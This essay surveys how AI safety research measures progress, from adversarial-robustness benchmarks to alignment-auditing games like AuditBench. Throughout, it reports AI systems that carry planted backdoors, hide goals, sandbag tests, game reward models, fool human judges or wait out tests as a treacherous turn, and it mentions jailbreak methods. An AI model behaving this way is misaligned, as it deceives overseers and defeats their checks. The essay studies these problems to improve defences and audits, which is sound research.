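### Writing for anonymous reviewers

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader case for small problems in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts for people concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They argue that machine learning researchers are unusually good at solving technical problems once they are given a testable goal and a number to improve. Safety researchers should therefore break their long-term goals into small empirical problems that resemble the large ones. Many people can then work on each problem, and every paper has to convince anonymous reviewers of its value. Hendrycks and Woodside think conference reviewing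 has serious flaws, but they prefer it to going without outside criticism.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already put many of these concerns into terms such reviewers would accept. It sorts them into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model, and suggests experiments for each. According to the 2022 series, much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

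Research on backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears, illustrates the difference. The example for academics is a face-recognition system that opens a door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. For safety researchers, Hendrycks and Woodside present the same work as preparation for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system hides its plans until people can no longer stop it.

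The 2021 paper treats reward hacking and deception in the same practical way. It calls reward hacking "proxy gaming". If a neural network scores an agent's behaviour, the agent has an incentive to find inputs that the network scores too highly, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. Researchers can therefore test the network for such loopholes. To detect deception, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistent answers, which would imply that a model sometimes asserts things it doesn't believe. They also suggest testing a detector of hidden behaviour by planting a known behaviour in a model and seeing whether the detector finds it.

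Turning such a suggestion into a successful benchmark is a separate difficulty. *Devising ML Metrics*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, lists ease of use, cost, tractability, resistance to gaming, room for new methods and a connection to a real problem among the factors that matter. These factors multiply, so a serious weakness in one can ruin a benchmark. If all six scored 0.9 out of 1, their product would be 0.53, but if one fell to 0.1, the product would be 0.06. The history of robustness research suggests that a connection to a real problem matters less than this multiplication implies. Norm-bounded robustness did well on most of the other factors and attracted thousands of papers, even though critics had questioned its connection to real attacks since 2018.

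Reviewers have also had to learn how to assess benchmarks. In slides explaining why NeurIPS needed a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, Joaquin Vanschoren counted only 4 papers introducing datasets and 10 introducing benchmarks among 1,903 accepted papers. He wrote that most reviewers did not know how to review such work. The separate track made new measures easier to publish, which helps alignment researchers whose main contribution is a measure.

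Some alignment problems suit benchmarks better than others. Hendrycks and Woodside are wary of metrics that depend heavily on human evaluation, because it is slow, expensive and noisy. Avoiding such metrics is reasonable for reward hacking, where fixed rules can often detect an exploit, but awkward for scalable oversight, where human judgement is part of what researchers need to study. An oversight researcher who avoids them will probably replace the human judge with a weaker model, which makes the experiment easier to publish but less relevant to human oversight.

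Reviewers who have read only about the face-recognition system can judge whether a backdoor detector works, but they have no reason to ask whether it would catch a treacherous turn, so someone else has to keep asking. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized a similar danger in robustness research. They wrote that simplified problems help drive progress but advised against focusing too heavily on any one of them. They suggested studying attacks that people can see or that the defender hasn't been told about in advance.

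### Necessary but not sufficient

The usual defence of a toy problem is that solving it is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for solving the real one. Rando and colleagues describe norm-bounded robustness in this way. Let T be the set of changes that the toy problem allows and R the set that a real attacker could make. If R contains everything in T, then:

robust accuracy against R ≤ robust accuracy against T

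The real attacker can copy every attack that succeeds in the toy test and may have others. The leading CIFAR-10 model's 73.71% accuracy on that test is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against any attacker who can make the same changes and more. A model that fails the toy test badly will also fail against such an attacker.

Passing the toy test doesn't show that a defence will hold against a stronger attacker. A model whose accuracy is known only to be at most 73.71% might have a true accuracy of 70% against that attacker, or zero. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image defences with strong norm-bounded results may fail when someone changes the colours or adds a conspicuous patch. Language models can show the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence trained against an attack that aims for a fixed opening phrase. It resists other attacks that aim for the same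 phrase fairly well, but remains vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the request.

The inequality also depends on R containing T. A person putting a sticker on a road sign lacks the standard image attacker's knowledge of the model and control over every pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that defending an unreleased system may be practical when attackers can query it only a few times, or not at all. A model in that setting could fail the standard test completely and still be adequately protected.

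Rando and colleagues go further and argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully scoped problems have little hope with broader ones. This is a prediction about research, and it doesn't follow from the inequality. A toy problem can be harder than the real one if it gives the attacker unrealistic powers, as norm-bounded robustness may have done. The prediction is more convincing when the toy problem is plainly an easier version of the real one, such as getting a model to withhold one kind of harmful answer instead of all of them.

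For alignment problems, it is often unclear whether the real problem includes the toy problem. A detector might fail on lies researchers told a model to tell, yet work on lies a model tells for its own ends, if the two kinds of lie look different inside the model. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves list the criticisms that honesty research goads models into lying in contrived situations and that real hidden behaviour may be hidden very differently from a planted backdoor. If either criticism is right, failing the toy test would be weaker evidence against a method than it was for images, and passing it would still be little evidence that the method works on the real problem.

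### Objections and replies

One of the objections Rando and colleagues answer is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned to real security. On this view, researchers could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking, with a limit on how many words the attacker may add, but mostly chose not to. This is a good objection to any demand that everyone work on formal problems. It is a weaker objection to the proposal that authors state their purpose, which allows work on both formal problems and real security.

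Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying pictures, because a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, while a classifier must recognize guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that it is still hard to define what the model must never do, because an attacker can break a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions.

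Rando and colleagues respond to the objections that several layers of protection around a model will be enough and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that layered systems have protected users, but worry that complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. They also grant that models may have become safer on average, but they saw little improvement in the worst case, and a rare successful attack matters more as models become able to do more damage.

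Schwinn and colleagues raise a more direct objection to their own proposals, that simplified problems could distract researchers from real threats. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models. The automatic attacks had missed this, and a better search for a hidden key might have missed it too. Simplified problems may also go out of date as models improve. Schwinn and colleagues respond that their approach is complementary, so some researchers would continue to study whole systems.

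The example of image generation does little to excuse poor tests of defences, or of detectors for deception. Beyer and colleagues note that image generation advanced rapidly while researchers criticized its standard metrics for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. This suggests that careful measurement may be less important than both groups suppose, but people could see that the pictures were getting better. Security researchers have no such independent check, because a weak defence and a strong one look the same until a capable attacker tests them.

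The leaderboard's history is a stronger reason for doubt. Robust accuracy rose only slowly even after researchers had a good shared test. Better measurement made false claims easier to catch but left the problem just as hard. Rando and colleagues accept that well-defined sub-problems may remain unsolved for a long time, but argue that researchers could at least compare methods and build on reliable results. That is a strong argument for measuring a chosen sub-problem carefully, but neither group offers a procedure for deciding which sub-problems deserve years of work.

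## The case for questioning the problem before measuring it

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already suggested that security researchers choose a problem by starting from a system that somebody has a reason to attack, working out what that attacker could do, and only then writing the rules of a benchmark. Most papers on defences had skipped the first two steps. Well over fifty shared the same norm-budget rules, few discussed a real situation at any length, and Gilmer's team knew of no applied work that used those rules to secure a real system. They concluded that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. If so, better tests would only have measured performance on the wrong problem more accurately.

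### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit to the model.

| Kind of action | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that a person can't detect any difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
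| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | An innocent-sounding advert that gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, a pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, and an automated system looks for copies and shuts them down. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but happily put up with them to see the fight, so the pirate only has to keep it watchable.

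These attacks fall outside the norm budget. A white border over a dark part of the picture changes the colour values by up to 255 steps, and the standard budget allows eight. A detector could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still miss the stream.

The budget best matches the indistinguishable kind of change. If it is small enough, a person can't see any difference, but it leaves out many other changes that people wouldn't notice, such as the one-pixel shift, and even more of the content-preserving changes. It fits the other three kinds badly because the attacker may have no original to stay close to, as when a spammer writes a new message. Yet indistinguishable change was the only kind for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real example. Some attackers would benefit from being harder to notice, but if an invisible change didn't work, they could try a visible one.

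Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether an attacker would bother to fool the model. Papers often justified their defences with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind can also blow them down.

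### Would a better score have helped?

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection a good score gave by attacking the best defence then known for MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The defence was a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background without limit. A person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and produced an error within six tries half the time.

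A larger budget would not have solved this, because any budget large enough to include the altered pictures would also have included pictures of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong. The defence had passed a fair test of the property it was designed for, so the weakness lay in the choice of property. MNIST is a very simple dataset, though, and Mądry and colleagues had not claimed that their defence would resist such attacks.

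An even simpler method is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The 2024 leader on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, so the attack would take about 16 tries on average. The best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%, so it would take about 200. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a defence raises the error rate on unaltered pictures, researchers should assume it makes the system less secure.

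Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, recorded a different view in the same paper. He thought that the number of errors mattered less to an attacker than whether they were easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. Defenders should therefore estimate how often they will face an attack. If p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when:

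p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives an example from the ImageNet photo collection in which the robust model is worth using if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is similar, at about 7.3%, because the 2024 leader gains 73.71 points under attack, assuming the ordinary model gets nothing right, and loses 5.82 points on unaltered pictures. The threshold could be higher, because the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The calculation also counts only attackers who stay within the norm budget, and Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers had any reason to.

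### A deliberate simplification

Goodfellow agreed that the norm budget did not describe a current security problem. He called it the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that biologists study because it is convenient. In his account, researchers had misunderstood the budget's purpose, which was to let them reuse labels. A benchmark needs a correct label for every picture an attacker might produce, and asking people to label them all is slow and expensive. A new picture that is close enough to a labeled one can take the same label. The budget should therefore be as large as possible while the labels stay correct, whether or not people can see the change.

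This also explains the choice of norm. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every value in a picture of a handwritten 4 doesn't turn it into another digit. Measured by straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm, the noisy picture in Goodfellow's example is 4.8 away from the original. But MNIST contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart, so an ℓ2 budget that allowed the noise could also allow an attacker to turn a 4 into a 9. In the ℓ∞ norm, the noisy picture is only 0.3 away, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. (Goodfellow left out the digit 1, since many 1s look like 7s.)

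More realistic rules would be much harder to write down. A blog reply to Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that formally defining a "content-preserving" change requires knowing which pictures a person would treat as equivalent for the task, and working that out may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues recognized the problem, since some of the best measures of image similarity relied on neural networks. They suggested collecting several families of changes that clearly preserve content, such as added lines or altered backgrounds, and keeping some of them out of training so that a defence would face kinds of change its designer hadn't prepared it for. This is a weaker test than a search for the worst case, but they expected it to give more reliable results.

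The simplification was reasonable, and researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that this had not happened. The best methods essentially trained directly on the benchmark's measure, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. That was a good reason to look for another simplified problem, or at least to stop presenting this one as security research. Goodfellow still considered the work useful basic research if it taught people something fundamental about neural networks.

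Many papers claimed more than that. Alex Ray, writing from the perspective of alignment research, recalled rooms of conference posters on attacks and training within the "epsilon-ball", the set of inputs that the norm budget allows. Nearly all of them claimed to help with AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalization, and Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. This is one person's recollection, but the papers that Gilmer and colleagues quote did make similarly broad claims about security. Ray also worried that training against known errors removes only the problems researchers can see. An alignment benchmark could encourage the same habit if researchers optimize its score and describe the result as progress on deception or reward hacking in general.

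### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that includes the adversarial example problem, warning that if they did, "you're going to lose."

One problem contains another if any solution to the first would also solve the second. Suppose a benchmark requires that a reward model (a network that scores an AI system's behaviour during training) never give bad behaviour a high score, whatever camera image it receives. The possible images include slightly altered ones, so meeting this requirement would also solve a version of the adversarial example problem. A benchmark that counts how often a coding model tampers with its tests on a fixed set of tasks is much less demanding.

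Carlini's prediction is based on thousands of papers that failed to solve the image problem, but a different setting might be easier. When someone at the talk asked about language models, he agreed that text might be easier to defend, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs. He was more worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

He still recommends thinking about an adversary, even when nobody expects an attack. If someone trying to make a system fail can't do it, he argues, chance won't either. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If people then use the system a billion times, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. An adversary who searches for the failure might find it before anyone relies on the system.

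The argument works only if the adversary can choose anything that chance might produce. The norm budget doesn't allow this, since fog or a tilted camera can change a picture by much more than 8/255. The adversary must also be able to find failures that exist, which the weak attacks in many defence papers could not do.

Some failures may be impossible for any tester to trigger. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on the ideas of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an AI system with a hidden rule to kill everyone if its input contains the solution to a particular logic problem. If the problem is hard enough, testers will never trigger the rule. The solution is also very unlikely to appear by chance, but someone who already knew it could trigger the rule. One possible remedy is to credit testers for describing such an input, even if they can't produce it.

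A successful attack is harder to interpret, because an attack's success rate doesn't measure how often the system will fail when nobody is attacking it. In the linear cat-and-dog example, the attack succeeded, but random noise would need about 29 times its typical effect to turn the cat into a dog, which would practically never happen. Errors under attack and errors under random noise are still related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) presents evidence that in image classifiers they have the same underlying cause, so reducing one should help to reduce the other.

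### An adversary without an attacker

Many alignment failures would happen with no outside attacker. In *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, an imaginary sceptic accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would exploit any flaw in its safety measures, but asks why developers would end up with a misaligned one. On this view, the habits of computer security don't apply until there is an opponent.

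*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies that the training process can put developers and their system at odds. Suppose a system's safety depends on a false assumption. A system that learns better than people do may discover the error or its consequences. The developers want it to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts. This explains how pressure could arise without an attacker, but it doesn't show that the pressure would lead to the worst possible behaviour, since a system can learn about a flaw without having a reason to exploit it.

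Ordinary examples of such pressure already exist. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a system that learned to fool human judges by appearing to grasp an object without doing so. It also notes that reward models for language can give high scores to gibberish. In both cases the adversary is the training process, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. Gilmer and colleagues made the same connection when they described adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimize for it.

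A sufficiently capable model could also become an adversary. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes a model motivated to perform well in training and evaluations from a "classic schemer", an intelligent adversary. It describes the first kind as notably safer in many ways. According to *Useful does not mean secure*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks developers should never build a powerful system that works against them and then rely on defeating it.

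A test's difficulty should depend on which of these adversaries it represents. Developers can limit how long the training process searches and what it searches against, so a reward model may only need to withstand that limited search. A scheming model might recognize a test and wait for a better opportunity, which is a much stronger reason to assume the worst. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. A benchmark that requires worst-case safety without distinguishing these reasons has the same fault, and can make a manageable training problem look as hard as defeating a superintelligent opponent.

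The consequences of a failure matter too. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model awards 1 point for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for a crash. The model also mistakenly awards 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker could use this error to make the car drive in circles, which is annoying but not deadly. A benchmark that weighted all errors equally would treat this reward model as a failure, even though it still penalizes crashes heavily.

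### Building with parts that can fail

FAR.AI mainly proposes designing alignment methods that still work when some components are vulnerable, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment. Many plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper systems, such as a reward model that provides feedback or a tool for detecting hidden goals. FAR.AI is most worried that the main system will exploit its helpers. It rates this risk as high when the main system trains on a helper's score, and lower when the main system only imitates human examples.

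More capable systems may still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go programs had seemed unusually hard to attack because they are built to beat opponents. In 2023, FAR.AI gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

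One model for the alternative is computer security, where engineers fix the flaws they find in a program but also restrict what it may do, so that the remaining flaws cause less damage. FAR.AI suggests keeping the main system away from any helper it doesn't need for training, and not using that helper's results to adjust the training. Otherwise, each time developers adjust the training and retest, the system has another chance to get past the helper.

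Another suggestion is to use several helpers of different kinds and investigate whenever any one of them gives a warning. Three helpers that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour will together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are completely independent, but the full 10% if they all miss the same behaviour. Adversarial examples often carry over between models, so a benchmark that scores each helper separately and assumes independent mistakes could make the combination look up to a hundred times safer than it is.

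Some training methods may already be fault tolerant. A critic in the online discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. In this method, people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the main model trains to earn high predicted scores. If people keep judging new answers, they can correct the reward model whenever the main model begins to exploit it. The reward model then only has to be accurate on the main model's current answers. On this view, poor robustness mainly means that people have to give more feedback.

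A respondent accepted much of this but questioned how much feedback it would take. The method is practical if each correction also fixes many similar errors, but if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, they might as well drop the reward model and score the answers themselves. The respondent preferred systems that don't need robustness and suggested one way to get closer to that. Developers would train the main model for a while, collect human judgements of the result and update the reward model. They would then return the main model to its earlier state and train it again, so that it keeps nothing it learned from exploiting the old reward model.

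This would probably be slower than the usual method, and the reply proposed measuring the slowdown to estimate how much efficiency is lost to the lack of robustness. Researchers could compare this estimate across methods, and it would cover a whole training process instead of one component under unlimited attack. But the procedure depends on people recognizing a bad answer when they see one, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where they can't.

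## The dispute over progress metrics for alignment

In August 2025, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a number for measuring progress in one branch of alignment research. Replies on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, included a forceful case for distrusting early metrics.

### A number for alignment auditing

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, began by comparing alignment with other machine learning research. People who design new model architectures know what their job is because they agree on a number to improve, while alignment researchers find it hard even to describe their own job. In a conversation Marks invented, a researcher explains that a fix for reward hacking would be welcome but might not count as real progress on alignment, depending on how it worked.

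Marks thought this vagueness caused several problems. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which lines of research are making progress. A few prominent thinkers end up setting the direction, and they may be wrong. Researchers learn whether a project succeeded mainly from how people receive the finished paper.

His number comes from alignment auditing, the practice of examining a model to find out whether it has hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. To practise, researchers build a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known flaw, and see whether an auditor can find the flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind that Marks later helped to build.

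1. Researchers train a language model to have one hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.
2. They train it further not to confess.
3. An auditing agent, which is a second language model, chats with the test model without knowing what the behaviour is. It may also have an extra tool, for example one that reads the test model's internal calculations.
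4. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must list ten guesses. A third model checks whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour.
5. The researchers repeat the audit 16 times for each combination of test model and tool.

The score is the share of audits in which the agent finds the behaviour, and a tool is judged by how much it raises that share above what the agent achieves by chatting alone. Marks proposed that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise this score. The scoring doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so a high score doesn't show that an auditor would avoid false alarms.

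People can play the same game, but each person can audit a test model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model whose hidden goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, and three of the teams found it. Human audits are also slow. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. Even in their trial game, in which the team hiding the flaws made only a token effort, the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models. By comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 set-ups on 56 models, with 16 audits for each combination, or 11,648 audits in total.

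Building the test models takes the most work. Marks estimated that the one in Anthropic's game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one researcher, about 30% of it spent on developing a new training method. He guessed that he could now build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

Marks also attached several caveats. In August 2025 there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. Heavy training had made it less coherent than a normal model, and some of its training documents more or less stated its secret. People who know the answer can also accidentally steer an agent towards it when they write the agent's instructions, because most of the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis. He therefore claimed only that his number was the right kind of metric.

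Marks also worried that researchers who tested only on planted flaws would develop techniques that work only on planted flaws. He wanted some tests to use flaws that arose naturally, such as the excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so he suggested using the problems people discovered after a model's release as the answer key.

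### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, strongly disagreed. He called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones on a common scale. He also thought Marks was copying the wrong fields. In Ngo's view, alignment is a serious problem largely because machine learning pursues numbers instead of deep explanations of how artificial minds work.

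Ngo believed that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray, and he expected any metric for alignment to be bad. He argued that researchers have to specify a metric beforehand, and that the bigger a breakthrough is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. For example, predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists after Galileo had organised their field around improving a number, he argued, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which number mattered.

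Ngo saw most of the costs Marks had listed as signs of a healthy young science. He argued that newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure what to work on, and that good researchers can judge their own work by whether their theories predict what happens, without waiting for their peers to agree on a score. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and feared that Marks's advice would lead them to optimize somebody else's proxy.

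Marks agreed that bad metrics were worse than none. He didn't want people to introduce metrics in general and expected that to go badly. He was defending one particular metric, reached after long thought and several technical advances, and he asked for arguments against that one. He added that Ngo's examples counted equally against proposing any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric. Solving a problem that no one else can solve is also good evidence that an insight is real. In 1945, for example, physicists showed that they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

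Marks made the stronger case on the narrow point, since Ngo didn't say what was wrong with measuring auditors in particular. Ngo also accepted that some people should do engineering, where the goal is known in advance, and finding a hidden flaw is closer to engineering than to discovering evolution. But that Marks chose his metric carefully is only weak evidence that it is good, since leading researchers also chose the norm budget, and Goodfellow knew it was a simplification. Whether auditing scores are better than the norm budget depends on the test models, which were the subject of the other replies.

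### Doubts about the test models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research liked the proposal. His largest concern was that the test models would differ from the systems he fears most. Current models are unreliable at concealing secret aims, so an auditor can often catch them by provoking them in conversation. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on those systems, and a tool that succeeds because the test model conceals its aims poorly may fail on a model that conceals them better. He also pointed out that a tool might greatly help an AI agent by saving it effort, yet hardly help a person who could have made the effort anyway.

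Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, guessed that most of the difficulty and most of the value come from building good test models. He expected a given method to find a given flaw almost always or almost never. If so, the most useful test model would be one on which every existing method fails, and the most useful new method would succeed on it nearly every time. He cared much less about an improvement from 50% to 60%. He said research on AI capabilities is different because it often advances through the accumulation of small gains, and progress on one benchmark tends to bring progress on others.

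Roger also doubted that agents added much, since researchers had already got a fairly good sense of which tools worked by trying them on Anthropic's test model themselves. Marks agreed that the test models were important but still wanted agents. Agents let a single researcher run the game several times during a project, and he said that success at the game could not serve as a progress metric without that.

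### What auditing benchmarks have found

AuditBench, which appeared in early 2026, contains 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into a model in four different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits using chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, another model writes many varied openings, and the test model continues them as raw text, without the usual chat format.

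Tools that look inside the test model did less well. In 2025, Marks had suggested that results from Anthropic's single test model might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, was becoming useful for alignment. *AuditBench* used more test models, a different agent and different tools, and the best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Marks had hoped for a common result to argue about, and two commenters on the announcement of *AuditBench* disagreed about what this one meant. One found it especially surprising because the builders had trained the models to resist questioning, which should have put the tools based on questioning at a disadvantage, and took it as a meaningful setback for interpretability in auditing. The other replied that it counted mostly against current methods, since researchers might still find much better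 ones.

The average depends heavily on how the builders made the test models. They trained half on fictional documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool found the behaviour in about 85% of audits of the models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of the others. The same tool would have scored about 85% or 31% on a suite made entirely of one kind, and nobody knows which kind is more like a future model with a real flaw. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

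Results for individual behaviours often resemble Roger's prediction. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 15 with either of two tools. Progress on one behaviour also didn't guarantee progress on another. Summaries from Petri, an automated program for probing models, raised the agent's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 audits on models that defer too readily to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models that secretly put animal welfare first.

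Roger's doubts about agents hold up less well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up good evidence when they tested it separately and still not help the agent. One tool pointed to programming competitions when applied to a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. This might be a weakness of the agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a person might have followed the clue. Greenblatt's worry about the difference between agents and people applies here too, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

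Research on how people build test models supports his main worry, that these models are unlike the real danger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed ordinary web text to test models and to the original models they were made from, then subtracted one set of internal values from the other. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the text had nothing to do with food. An agent given such clues was over 30 times better at identifying details of the hidden training than agents that could only chat. Mixing unrelated material into the training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. A flaw that emerges during ordinary training might leave no such trace, so a tool could do very well on test models and find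 nothing in a real one.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much it matters how a model organism is built. They trained three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, into small models in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Which training methods made a quirk easier to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to find when the data that taught them was part of a model's normal training, and usually much harder when one model had learned them from another model's outputs. Both methods are arguably closer to how a real flaw might arise.

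Training can also make a test model unrealistically hard to audit. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave models a secret rule for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, and tested whether an agent could predict the models' answers in new cases. They accepted an artificial task so that they would know the rule exactly. They argued that failures would still be informative, because a method that struggles in such favourable conditions is unlikely to work in a real audit.

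That argument assumes the test models are undamaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had made them worse at conversation and had made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They then retrained the models by another method. The more general ability a model regained, the more one interpretability tool tended to improve at recovering the rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools may have failed because the models were damaged.

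Even a poor robustness score was at least an upper bound, but an auditing tool's score on test models could be higher or lower than its success on real ones. Traces of training make a test model too easy to audit, while damage can make it too hard. Wang and colleagues recommend checking every test model for such damage and averaging its parameters with the original model's, which repairs some of the damage but can weaken the planted behaviour. Meanwhile, other researchers have begun to use AuditBench as a shared test. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for example, evaluates two new methods on it.

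### Structural proxies

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by not planting flaws at all. A 2026 proposal recommends studying "structural proxies", which are problems that today's systems already have and that seem to arise from the same process as a feared future problem. Researchers looking for a structural proxy start with the process, such as a model learning something slightly different from what people meant to teach it, and look for places where this already happens. Builders of model organisms usually start with the feared behaviour instead and get a model to show it.

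One example is getting a very capable model to report what it knows instead of what people expect to hear. The suggested proxy is whether a current model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Training a model to give consistent answers wouldn't be enough, because it might consistently say what people expect. Focusing on the process helps researchers decide which work on the proxy is relevant. But the approach assumes that future problems will resemble present ones, so failure on a proxy should worry researchers more than success should reassure them.

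Adversarial examples are another suggested proxy, because an attack exploits the gap between what people wanted a model to learn and what it learned. Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher, had made a similar case in 2024. People recognise a tortoise without being able to write down how, so they teach machines with labelled pictures, and developers convey human values to AI systems in a similarly indirect way. In both cases, the machine may agree with people almost all the time and still have failures that are nearly impossible to find by chance but easy to find by searching. Fort thought the vision problem was probably much easier than alignment and that researchers would have to solve it on the way. Carlini, by contrast, advised avoiding any alignment problem that contains it.

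Fort and a colleague also developed a defence inspired by biology. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. They reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the best score on RobustBench. When someone started with a blank image and searched for changes that would make the model classify it as a cat, the result had cat-like features, which suggested that the model relied on the same cues as a person.

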